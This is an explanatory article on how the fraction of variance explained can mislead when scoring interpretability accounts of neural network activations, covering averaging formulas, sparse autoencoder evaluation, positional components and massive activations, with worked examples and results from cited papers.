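# How fraction of variance explained can mislead about neural network representations

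## What fraction of variance explained measures

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures how closely a simplified account of a neural network's internal state matches that state. It is the R² of regression, computed over vectors instead of single numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, commonly treat a high FVE as evidence that an account is good. But FVE can also be high because a few very large numbers inside the network contribute most of the variance, and an account of an untrained network can score well too.

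### Activations and their variance

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it has one vector of numbers for each token, called the activation. (Image models use patches of the image instead of tokens.) Most current language models are transformers, in which the activation studied is often the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

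To measure how activations vary, researchers collect them for many tokens at one layer and centre them by subtracting the mean activation from each. The total variance is the average squared length of the centred activations. It equals the sum of the variances of the coordinates, because a vector's squared length is the sum of its squared coordinates. A coordinate with ten times the standard deviation of another therefore contributes a hundred times as much to the total variance.

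The total variance can also be divided along directions other than the coordinate axes. Principal component analysis uses directions computed from the data. The first principal component (PC1) is the direction along which the centred activations vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. The eigenvalues add up to the same total as the coordinate variances, so each component accounts for a definite fraction of that total.

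Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, illustrate this with nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth. The first principal component represents overall size and accounts for 78.8% of the variance. The second represents an aspect of shape and accounts for 16.7%. The teeth fall into two groups along the second component, and these groups probably came from different animals. The review describes 70% of total variance as a common, "if subjective", cut-off for how many components to keep. An analyst using that cut-off would keep only the first component and discard the one that separates the groups.

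### The formula

Write x for an activation, x̂ for the reconstruction that an account offers in its place, and x̄ for the mean activation. Then

FVE = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

where ‖ ‖² stands for squared length and both sums run over all the tokens in the sample. The ratio on the right is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), so FVE = 1 − FVU. This is the pooled form, in which all the errors go into one sum before the division. Some software averages a separate ratio for each token instead, a discrepancy that the forum post *PSA* points out.

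An FVE of 1 means that every reconstruction is exact. An FVE of 0 means that the reconstructions have the same total squared error as predicting the mean activation every time. The FVE is negative when their error is larger than that.

The four points (1, 1), (1, 3), (9, 1) and (9, 3), whose mean is (5, 2), are enough to show all of these cases.

| Reconstruction | Squared errors | Sum | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
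| The mean, (5, 2), for every point | 17, 17, 17, 17 | 68 | 0 |
| First coordinate exact, second always 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.94 |
| Second coordinate exact, first always 5 | 16, 16, 16, 16 | 64 | 0.06 |
| (0, 0) for every point | 2, 10, 82, 90 | 184 | −1.71 |

PC1 of these points is the horizontal direction, which has 64/68, or 94%, of the variance. A reconstruction that gets only this direction right scores 0.94, although it contains no information about the vertical coordinate. Whether that is a serious loss depends on what the network does with the vertical coordinate, which the formula does not take into account.

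### Scoring a dictionary

One use of FVE is to measure how well a method reconstructs activations from a fixed set of directions, called a dictionary. People build dictionaries because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents many more features than it has dimensions, that each feature has its own direction, and that only a few features are present on any one token. If that is right, we should be able to write each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set.

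The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with one wide hidden layer. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a weight matrix, adds a constant and sets all but a few positive results to zero. This gives a list of strengths z₁, z₂ and so on. The decoder has a direction dⱼ for each strength and rebuilds the activation as x̂ = b + Σ zⱼdⱼ, where b is a learned constant vector. Each element of the dictionary, with its direction and strength, is called a latent. Many papers call latents "features", which assumes that they match what the network represents.

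Training reduces the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping the strengths sparse. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) added a penalty on the sum of the strengths in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an early application to the residual stream. Newer designs often limit the number of active latents directly. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the k strongest latents for each token. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, at L0 values from 80 to 320. Fewer than one latent in 200 was active on a typical token.

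An SAE's FVE means little without its L0, because using more latents per token generally improves reconstruction. Papers on new SAE designs therefore tend to plot reconstruction against sparsity and count a higher curve as progress. In *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) regard a good curve as necessary but not sufficient. An infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct perfectly by giving every activation its own latent, but it would amount to a lookup table. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) object to treating L0 as a free choice. In their experiments, an SAE with the wrong L0 fails to separate the model's underlying features, and one whose L0 is too low mixes them together.

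FVE also applies to methods without a dictionary, as long as they output a reconstruction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in prose and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. FVE rose from about 0.3 to 0.4 at the start of training to 0.6 to 0.8 by the end, but the descriptions still sometimes contained false statements about the input text. The researchers scaled every activation to length one beforehand, so their values are not directly comparable with an FVE on raw activations.

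### Scoring a hypothesised variable

The other use starts from a guess about what the activations encode. A researcher picks a variable, such as part of speech, and sets each token's x̂ to the average activation of all tokens with the same value of that variable. If the two left-hand points in the example above came from nouns and the two right-hand points from verbs, the averages would be (1, 2) and (9, 2), and part of speech would have an FVE of 0.94.

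Real figures for grammar are far lower. *Everyone Was Right* (Houghton, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied words that occur in two grammatical classes, such as "walk" as noun and verb, in six language models. It first divided each coordinate of the activations by its standard deviation, so that a few coordinates with very large variance would not dominate the result. It then split each activation into parts for the word, the class, and the particular combination of the two, plus a remainder that depends on the context. Word identity accounts for 19% to 38% of the variance, class for 1% to 3%, the combination for 2% to 8%, and context for 56% to 72%.

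A variable can have a very small share of the variance, as grammatical class does here, and still be easy to read from the activations. Houghton and colleagues tested this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off the activations. They removed the average difference between the two classes and used the probe to tell a word's noun uses from its verb uses by what was left. It was right up to 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

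### The automated interpretability score

FVE describes a dictionary as a whole and doesn't measure whether a person could understand any one latent. Many papers therefore also report an automated interpretability score. A language model writes a short description of what passages where a latent is active have in common. A model then uses this description to predict where the latent is active in other passages, and the score measures how good those predictions are.

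In the original version, called simulation, the model predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report a score of 0.55 for a latent described as being about the letter W and words that begin with it, 0.19 for one about legal terms and court cases, and −0.11 for one about actions by a subject or object, which is worse than having no description.

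Simulation takes a lot of compute, and two tests that need less, both from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), have largely replaced it. In detection, the model picks out the passages in which the latent is active. In fuzzing, it is given passages with certain tokens marked and classifies the marks as correct or incorrect. If the description is about positions in American football, it should accept a passage with "tight end" marked and reject one with "about" and "men" marked. Researchers often summarise the answers as the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random correct example ranks above a random incorrect one. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

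According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variance in these scores, so comparing scores across papers with different pipelines is risky. The tests also measure only where a latent is active, so a latent can score highly for responding to one particular word even if the network doesn't use it.

### Three inferences from a high figure

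A high FVE does not by itself imply that an account captures most of what the activations contain, that its latents are the network's own features, or that the network learned these features in training. Readers tend to draw these conclusions when they see a high FVE, perhaps alongside a good interpretability score, but each conclusion needs a separate check.

SAEs can explain nearly all the variance and still miss much of the content, most plainly when one direction holds nearly all the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The first principal component (PC1) alone accounts for about 99.9% of the variance in this model because of massive activations, which are extremely large values in fixed coordinates on a few tokens. The SAEs explain 99.96% of the total variance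 but miss 33% of the variance outside PC1. Detecting this requires a separate score for the remaining directions.

Testing whether a good reconstruction uses the right features is harder, because nobody has a list of a real network's features to compare with. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built artificial activations from features they chose themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them to make each activation, using some directions far more often than others. Then they trained four kinds of SAE with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching numbers that would be unknown for a real model. All four reached an FVE of about 0.71. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent, while the best, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%.

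The result does not mean that every SAE fails. When all directions were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. But in the same setting, another design, BatchTopK, found only three of the 3,200 directions, with an FVE of about 0.67. So an SAE can have a respectable FVE even when its dictionary is wrong. On real activations, where the true directions are unknown, researchers can check an SAE by comparing it with a dictionary of random directions on the same measures.

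An SAE may describe a network's activations correctly even if the structure it finds did not come from training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia research models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, the trained and random models gave similar reconstruction figures and fuzzing scores. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse and structured when it enters the network, and that random layers pass on much of this structure or even add to it. Researchers can check whether the structure comes from training by repeating the whole analysis on an untrained copy of the network.

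## Choosing the formula: averages, constant components and position

Several formulas are called "explained variance", and the same reconstructions can score 95% under one and 50% under another. The formulas differ in how they average over tokens and coordinates. They also differ in which baseline prediction scores zero, which may be the zero vector, the mean activation, or a better predictor such as the mean activation at each position in the text.

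### Three ways to average

For token n, write eₙ = ‖xₙ − x̂ₙ‖² for the squared error of its reconstruction and dₙ = ‖xₙ − x̄‖² for the squared distance of its activation from the mean. In this notation the pooled formula, which defines FVE, is 1 − Σeₙ / Σdₙ. The per-token formula divides for each token first and then averages the ratios over all N tokens:

per-token score = 1 − (1/N) Σ(eₙ / dₙ)

The per-dimension formula computes a separate FVE for each coordinate of the activation and takes the mean of those.

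The pooled and per-token formulas average the same ratios with different weights. The per-token formula weights every token equally, while the pooled formula weights each token by dₙ, so a token twice as far from the mean counts four times as much. With rₙ = eₙ/dₙ, the pooled FVU equals the per-token FVU, which is the plain average of rₙ, plus cov(dₙ, rₙ)/mean(dₙ). The two scores therefore agree when the relative error is uncorrelated with the squared distance from the mean.

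Suppose that 999 of 1,000 tokens lie at squared distance 1 from the mean, and that the reconstruction has a squared error of 0.5 on each of them. The remaining token lies at squared distance 9,000, and its reconstruction is exact. The errors sum to 499.5 and the squared distances to 9,999, which gives a pooled FVE of 95%. The per-token score is 50%, because the error is half the squared distance for every token but one. The pooled figure correctly describes the variance, 90% of which comes from one token, but it greatly overstates how well a typical token is reconstructed.

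| Reconstruction of 1,000 tokens | Pooled | Per-token |
|---|---|---|
| 999 tokens at squared distance 1 with error 0.5; one at 9,000 with error 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 999 tokens at squared distance 1 with error 0; one at 9,000 with error 9,000 | 0.10 | 0.999 |
| 999 tokens at squared distance 1 with error 0.5; one at 0.001 with error 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The second row shows the reverse of the first, with one failure on a distant token ruining the pooled score of an otherwise perfect reconstruction. The third row shows a weakness of the per-token formula. A single token very close to the mean has a ratio of 500, which pulls the average down to about zero.

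Neither the pooled nor the per-token formula corrects for a coordinate that has far more variance than the others. For the earlier points (1, 1), (1, 3), (9, 1) and (9, 3), a reconstruction that gets the first coordinate right and always puts 2 for the second has a pooled FVE of 0.94. Its per-token score is also 0.94, because all four points are equally far from the mean. Its per-dimension score is 0.5, the average of 1 for the first coordinate and 0 for the second. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation and then pooling gives the same result as the per-dimension formula. Houghton and colleagues standardised in this way, so their grammar figures are per-dimension scores.

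The per-dimension score depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees without changing the points or the reconstruction, each new coordinate is an equal mixture of the two old ones. Each then has an FVE of 0.94, so their average is also 0.94. The pooled score stays the same under any rotation because rotation preserves squared lengths. A per-dimension score is informative only if the individual coordinates mean something. A coordinate that hardly varies can also dominate it, just as a token near the mean dominates the per-token score.

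Pooling over layers causes a further problem for methods that reconstruct several layers at once. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2024) reports that the average activation in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, is about 110 times as long after the last layer as at the input. Squared quantities can then differ by a factor of about 12,000, so a single pooled score would barely reflect how well the early layers are reconstructed. Computing a separate FVE for each layer avoids this.

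### What the software computes

The averaging rule matters most in shared tools, because their figures appear side by side in many papers. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls SAEBench the de facto standard for evaluating SAEs. Interpretability researcher Stefan Heimersheim (StefanHex) reported that both SAEBench and SAELens, a library for training and analysing SAEs, used the per-token formula. He noticed this when he compared pooled figures for his own clustering of activations with SAEBench's figures for SAEs and the results made no sense. The gap between the two formulas can be sizeable. Another researcher, trying to reproduce the clustering on a small Pythia model, got 60% with his own code and 72% with Heimersheim's implementation of the score.

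The discussion did not settle whether the per-token formula was a bug. One commenter thought it had to be one, because the result is not a fraction of the variance and the denominators can be close to zero. Another pointed to a line in SAELens that seemed to sum errors and distances separately. Heimersheim replied that this sum runs over the coordinates of a single vector, and that the code averages over tokens only after the division. He had the impression that people regarded the two formulas as alternative definitions. He preferred the pooled one and could not think of a natural quantity that the per-token one measures.

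The commenter is right to object to calling the per-token score FVE, since it is an average relative error and does not include the variance of the sample. The score can still measure how well a reconstruction does on a typical token, as long as a few tokens near the mean do not control the result. The median of the ratios would be a safer measure of this.

Heimersheim was in touch with SAEBench's developers about replacing the formula or offering both, and expected SAELens to follow. SAEBench's software page, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, offers a frozen branch that reproduces the original paper's results. Users of the same tool may therefore be running different code, so a reported figure needs the version number or, better, the formula. A quick way to check an installed version is to run its scoring function on artificial vectors like those in the first row of the table.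 The function returns 0.95 if it pools and 0.50 if it averages over tokens.

Comparisons that use one formula throughout are usually safer. Heimersheim found that pooled and per-token FVU were roughly proportional across a number of SAEs, with a different ratio at each of the two layers he plotted. We should expect this if an SAE's squared error is about the same however far a token is from the mean. If half the tokens are at squared distance 1 and half at 4, and the squared error is 0.5 on each, the pooled FVU is 0.5/2.5 = 0.20 and the per-token FVU is (0.5 + 0.125)/2 = 0.31. Halving the error halves both, so the ratio between them depends only on the activations at that layer. The ratio changes for an SAE that reconstructs distant tokens unusually well or badly.

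### Constant components

Activations usually have a mean that differs from zero. An uncentred score ignores this and divides the error by the total squared length:

uncentred score = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x‖²

The average squared length of an activation is m + V, where m is the squared length of the mean activation and V is the variance. If m is 9 and V is 1, predicting the mean for every token leaves an average squared error of 1, compared with an average squared length of 10. This prediction scores 90% on the uncentred formula but 0% on the centred one, the FVE. An SAE can score that 90% without using any latents, because the constant vector b in its decoder can supply the mean.

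The two scores convert into each other with one additional number, the ratio m/V:

FVU = (1 − uncentred score) × (1 + m/V)

An uncentred score of 95% corresponds to an FVE of 50% when m/V is 9, but to an FVE of 94.5% when m/V is 0.1. Heimersheim at first forgot to subtract the mean in his clustering experiment, and correcting this barely changed his results. The effect of centring depends on the model and layer, so a paper that reports an uncentred score should also give m/V.

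The uncentred score is still in use. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, study how similar activations are at different places in a text, and use SAE latents as stand-ins for the features that persist from token to token. To show that the latents are adequate stand-ins, they report how well existing SAEs reconstruct the activations of five models with up to 9 billion parameters. The score is above 0.7 at every layer and above 0.8 at most layers. They call it explained variance "as is customary", but state that it is a fraction of squared norm. They also leave out a small number of tokens with extremely large activations, which would otherwise dominate the sums.

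The FVE that corresponds to an uncentred 0.8 depends on the mean. It is 0.6 if m equals V, but only 0.2 if m is three times V. This matters here because Cagnetta and Acevedo compute their correlations from activations with the mean already removed. Another of their experiments tests more directly whether the latents can stand in for the activations. When they removed all active latents in the deepest layer for which an SAE was available, the correlations fell by 44% to 68%, depending on the model and the text. They attribute part of what remained to the SAEs' imperfect reconstruction. The latents therefore carry much of the quantity under study, but probably less of it than "above 0.8" suggests.

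A different formula centres the errors as well. The documentation of permetrics, a library of performance metrics, distinguishes R² from an "explained variance score", which is one minus the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the data. Taking the variance removes the average error, so a reconstruction that is off by the same vector on every token would get a perfect explained variance score, however long that vector is, but a lower R². In an SAE, a wrong constant in the decoder would therefore not affect the explained variance score.

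### Splitting an activation into mean, position, context and remainder

The mean over all tokens is only the simplest thing that a reconstruction can get right without representing the content of a text. Activations also vary with position, which is the index of a token counted from the start of the input. Song and Zhong separate this effect from others by running many sequences of the same length through a model and averaging. They write the activation at position t of sequence c as a sum of four vectors:

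x(c,t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c,t)

The global mean μ is the average over all sequences and positions. The positional part pos(t) is the average over all sequences at position t, minus μ. The context part ctx(c) is the average over all positions in sequence c, minus μ. The remainder is what is left after subtracting the other three. It includes most of what distinguishes one word from the next, so it is not noise, and Song and Zhong note that it contains information specific to individual tokens.

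The split has the form of a two-way analysis of variance, with position and sequence as the two factors. Its usefulness for FVE comes from the fact that the sums of squares add up. With C sequences of T tokens each,

Σ‖x − μ‖² = C Σ‖pos(t)‖² + T Σ‖ctx(c)‖² + Σ‖resid(c,t)‖²

This holds because expanding the squared length on the left gives the three squares plus cross terms, and each type of cross term sums to zero. The positional vectors sum to zero over all positions, and the context vectors sum to zero over all sequences, because both are deviations from μ. The sum of pos(t)·ctx(c) over all pairs is the dot product of those two totals, so it is also zero. For a fixed position, the remainders sum to zero over the sequences, so their dot products with pos(t) do too. Likewise, for a fixed sequence, the remainders sum to zero over the positions, and so do their dot products with ctx(c). The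 argument doesn't require the positional and context vectors to be at right angles, though Song and Zhong find that they nearly are in most of the models they tested.

Two sequences of two tokens are enough for an example. To keep it simple, let each activation be a single number.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence A | 9 | 3 |
| Sequence B | 13 | 3 |

The global mean is 7. The positional parts are +4 and −4, the context parts are −1 for A and +1 for B, and the remainders are all −1 or +1. The total sum of squares is 4 + 16 + 36 + 16 = 72. Position contributes 64 of this, context 4 and the remainder 4. Predicting every activation from position alone therefore gives an FVE of 64/72, or 0.89, without any information about which text the model was given.

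Adding the shares for position and sequence requires a balanced sample, in which every position occurs equally often in every sequence. If sequence B stopped after its first token, the average at position 2 would come from A alone and would include anything specific to A. Real documents differ in length, and late positions occur only in long ones. Cutting all texts to a common length restores the balance. If that is impossible, a regression on position and sequence together can still separate the two effects, but their shares no longer sum to the variance they jointly explain.

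### How large the positional part is

Song and Zhong applied the split to four pretrained models, using sequences of 512 tokens. They left out the first token of each sequence because it receives much of the attention and distorts the results. To measure the relative norm of the positional part, they divided the largest singular value of the matrix of positional vectors by that of the matching matrix of centred activations. This ratio compares the spread of the positional part along its strongest direction with the spread of the activations along their own strongest direction.

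| Model | How position enters | Relative norm, web text | Relative norm, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | A learned vector for each position, added at the input | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| BERT | A learned vector for each position, added at the input | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| BLOOM | A distance penalty inside attention (ALiBi) | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Llama 2 | A rotation inside attention (rotary embedding) | 0.14 | 0.07 |

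These are averages over layers that vary widely. On web text, GPT-2's relative norm stays above 0.97 from the input to layer 8, then falls to 0.48 at layer 11 and 0.08 at layer 12. Song and Zhong suggest that the last layer no longer needs positional information because it feeds directly into the prediction.

A relative norm differs from a share of variance. If the strongest direction accounted for 10% of the variance and varied only with position, the relative norm would be 1, even though position might explain only that 10%. We can get an upper limit on position's share by squaring the relative norm and multiplying by the stable rank of the positional matrix, which is its total sum of squares divided by the sum of squares along its strongest direction. For Llama 2 on web text, the relative norm is about 0.15 and the stable rank is barely above 1 in all but the first and last of the layers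 listed, so position can explain at most 2.5% of the variance in those layers. For GPT-2, the limit is below 1% in the last layer, but it exceeds 100% in the early and middle layers and is therefore uninformative for them.

Position could therefore seriously inflate an FVE in the first eight layers of GPT-2, a popular model for small interpretability experiments. It has little effect in Llama 2 once the first token is excluded. This may be because GPT-2 and BERT add position to the activation itself, whereas BLOOM and Llama 2 build it into the attention calculation. With only four models, other explanations are possible.

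A dictionary could also reconstruct the positional part with a few directions that are unrelated to the text's content. Song and Zhong estimate that this part occupies about 11 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2, and between 8 and 13 dimensions in the other pretrained models. The positional vectors form a smooth curve in those dimensions, often a spiral, and a very similar shape appeared when Song and Zhong fed BLOOM random tokens.

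### Latents that track position

Some SAE latents track position. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, looked for them among dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. They used SAEs for the model Gemma 2 2B from Gemma Scope, a public collection. For each dense latent, they took 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens and measured how far each activation extends along the latent's decoder direction. They then calculated this value's rank correlations with the token's distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the input. They counted a latent as tracking position if any of these correlations was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

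Latents that track position in the sentence or paragraph are common before layer 10, while latents that track distance from the start of the input occur throughout the model. The paragraph latents did not respond when Sun and colleagues inserted artificial line breaks, so they seem to track real paragraph breaks, not just formatting.

Because dense latents are hard to interpret, some researchers had suspected that they were by-products of SAE training. Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 25 by deleting the directions of all dense latents from the activations and training a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had hardly any dense latents. When they instead deleted the directions of an equal number of other latents, the new SAE did have dense latents. The density therefore comes from the activations rather than the training method. However, this experiment treated dense latents as one group,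 and the evidence on position latents is correlational.

The search probably missed some position latents as well. A rank correlation picks up values that rise or fall steadily with distance, but the positional part that Song and Zhong describe curves through about a dozen dimensions. A latent that responds only in the middle of the input could have a correlation near zero. Removing the latents that a correlation test identifies therefore does not reliably remove position from a score. Subtracting the average activation at each position is more thorough.

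### Scoring a variable beyond a simple predictor

A researcher who proposes that activations encode some variable needs to know how much variance it explains beyond position and the identity of the current token. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) compared activations from running text with those the model produces for a single token on its own. The two had very high cosine similarity across all models and layers tested, though a large shared mean can also raise this measure. The single token that matched best was often nearly the same as the text's final token. Any variable that depends partly on the current token, such as part of speech, will look successful for that reason alone.

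The remedy is to fit the simple predictor first and to report what the variable adds to it:

1. Divide the texts into two sets, one for fitting and one for scoring, and keep each document whole.
2. On the fitting set, predict the activation from position, or from position and token identity together. This is the base account.
3. Fit a second account that contains the same predictors and the proposed variable. This is the full account.
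4. Compute the pooled FVE of both accounts on the scoring set, and from these the incremental FVE:

incremental FVE = (FVE full − FVE base) / (1 − FVE base)

If the base account has an FVE of 0.70 and the full account 0.80, the incremental FVE is 0.10/0.30, so the variable explains a third of the variance that position and token identity left unexplained. Statisticians call the incremental FVE a partial R². In the table with sequences A and B, position alone has an FVE of 64/72. Adding the context part raises this to 68/72, so the incremental FVE is 4/8, or one half.

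The incremental FVE also equals 1 minus the ratio of the full account's squared error to the base account's, so it is the ordinary formula with a stronger baseline. An uncentred score compares the error with that of predicting zero, and ordinary FVE compares it with that of predicting the mean. Incremental FVE with position as the base compares it with the error of predicting the mean at each position. To measure what one layer contributes, the base could instead be a linear prediction from the previous layer.

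All three numbers belong in the report. An incremental FVE of 0.5 means the variable explains an additional 40% of the total variance if the base explained 0.20, but only an additional 0.5% if the base explained 0.99.

The separate scoring set matters because averages fit noise. With C sequences, the average at each position will explain about 1/C of the variance even in random data, which is negligible for thousands of sequences. Averaging by token identity is much riskier. In a sample of 100,000 tokens with 50,000 different ones, the averages would explain about half the variance of pure noise. As a further check, Cagnetta and Acevedo accept a variable's share only if it changes by less than a factor of two when the number of fitting samples quadruples, whereas a share that came from noise alone would fall to a quarter.

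When the variable and the base overlap, the incremental FVE assigns all the variance they share to the base. This is deliberately strict, to prevent a variable from scoring well only because it correlates with others. Cagnetta and Acevedo demonstrate the problem with a small transformer trained on artificial sentences in which a hidden parent symbol generates each pair of neighbouring tokens. A linear probe recovers 11% to 23% of a parent's variance from activations that encode only the tokens below it, because parent and tokens are correlated. A regression that includes both parent and tokens attributes no variance to the parent when the activation encodes only a token. But if the network does represent both of two correlated variables, the incremental FVE can understate the contribution of the one being tested. Reporting the variable's FVE on its own as well shows how much of that FVE it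 shares with the base.

The formula also works for an SAE, with the SAE's FVE as the full figure and the FVE of the position averages as the base. But the SAE is not given the position averages and has to reconstruct the positional part itself, so it may do worse than the averages alone, which makes the result negative. One can score only the part of the activation that position does not determine by first subtracting the average activation at each position from the activations, and the average reconstruction at each position from the reconstructions. This hides any error that the SAE makes consistently at a given position, just as centring the errors hides a constant error.

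### When position belongs in the score

Whether to remove position depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that activations encode topic or grammatical class, position is a nuisance, and a score that includes it credits topic or class with variance that position explains. If the claim is that a dictionary captures most of what a layer represents, position should be included because it is part of what the layer represents. Sun and colleagues point out that predicting a full stop requires information about how far into the sentence the model is, and that such information is relevant at every token. An SAE that reconstructed topic perfectly but lost position would therefore omit information the network may need.

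There is some direct evidence that networks use the positional part. In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) split each activation into the average activation at its position (the positional vector) and the remainder (the semantic vector). They continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, in several versions that handle position differently. Then they removed one part or the other from selected tokens in the attention calculation and measured perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting text.

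| Version and tokens changed | Unchanged | Without positional vectors | Without semantic vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No position encoding, tokens 1–4 | 7.56 | over 1,000 | 8.20 |
| No position encoding, tokens 4–256 | 7.56 | 13.36 | 10.55 |
| Rotary encoding, tokens 1–4 | 6.06 | 12.28 | 6.63 |
| Rotary encoding, tokens 4–256 | 6.06 | 6.24 | 6.85 |

For the first four tokens, the positional vectors matter far more than the semantic ones. But these tokens are a special case. Later tokens direct much of their attention to them, and Dong and colleagues include the overall mean in the positional vector, so the intervention removes more than information about order. For tokens 4 to 256, the result depends on the model's position encoding. Without any, the positional vectors again matter more. With rotary encoding, which many current models use, removing them does less harm than removing the semantic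 vectors. A network can evidently depend on its positional part, but how much it does varies with its design and the tokens tested.

The same question applies to the context part. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that activations far apart in a text remain correlated, especially in deep layers, and that subtracting each sequence's own mean removes this long-range correlation. The sequence mean may encode information that stays relevant throughout a text, such as its topic, so they decline to call it an artefact. Subtracting it before scoring a dictionary could therefore remove content that the dictionary is supposed to capture. Software can subtract the sequence mean by accident if it computes the mean separately for each batch and a batch contains only one document.

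Subtracting the average at each index removes what depends on distance from the start of the input. It leaves most of the information about position within a sentence or paragraph, because sentences begin at different indices in different texts. Position within a sentence can easily be mistaken for grammatical role, since subjects tend to come early in English sentences and objects late. A base account for a grammatical variable should therefore include the distance from the last full stop as well as the index.

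## Finding outlier dimensions and massive activations

A pooled FVE can depend almost entirely on a few tokens whose vectors are far from the mean. Most large language models studied have such tokens, usually including the first token of the input. Very large values in a few fixed coordinates can make these vectors hundreds of times as long as the others. The large values are easy to find, but their share of the variance depends on the model, the layer, and the length and formatting of the texts.

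### Coordinates, values and tokens

The activations for one text can be arranged in a table with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate. An outlier dimension is a column whose values or variance far exceed those of the other columns. A high-norm token is a row whose vector is unusually long. A massive activation is a single cell with an extremely large value. The term comes from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which uses "activation" for one number, not for the whole vector.

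One massive activation makes its row a high-norm token and usually makes its column an outlier dimension by variance, even if every other value in the column is ordinary. If a coordinate has the value v on a fraction p of tokens and zero on the rest, its variance is p(1 − p)v². A value of 2,500 on one token in 128 gives a variance of about 48,000. An ordinary coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.5 has a variance of 0.25, so 4,096 of them have a total variance of about 1,000.

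A column can also be large without any massive activations. In the vision model MAE ViT-L, Sun, Chen and colleagues found a coordinate with uniformly large values across tokens. If such values hardly vary, they inflate only an uncentred score, because centring removes most of their effect.

Researchers knew about outlier dimensions before 2024. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* describes them as making the vectors of unrelated tokens point in similar directions, and *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) tested this by removing the one, three or five coordinates that contributed most to cosine similarity. Researchers working on model compression used a stricter definition, under which a coordinate must have values above 6 on at least 6% of tokens and in at least a quarter of layers. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 such coordinates in Meta's LLaMA2-7B and 25 in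 LLaMA2-13B, but none of them carried the massive activations. A search for coordinates that are large on many tokens can therefore miss the ones with the most variance.

### Size, location and effect

Sun, Chen and colleagues looked for extreme values in a range of models, using 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens. Their loose criterion for a massive activation is a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median.

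| Model | Largest magnitude | Median | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | The first token, and the first full stop or newline |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | The first token |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | The first token, delimiters, and some words such as "and" and "of" |

A short text produces about 40,000 values at one layer of LLaMA2-7B, and at most four of them are massive. They occur in the same two coordinates whatever the text. Across 100 sequences, the largest value averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5% of the mean.

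To test whether the model's performance depends on these values, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed them at the layer where they first appear and then ran the remaining layers. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

| Change | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
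| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Massive activations set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

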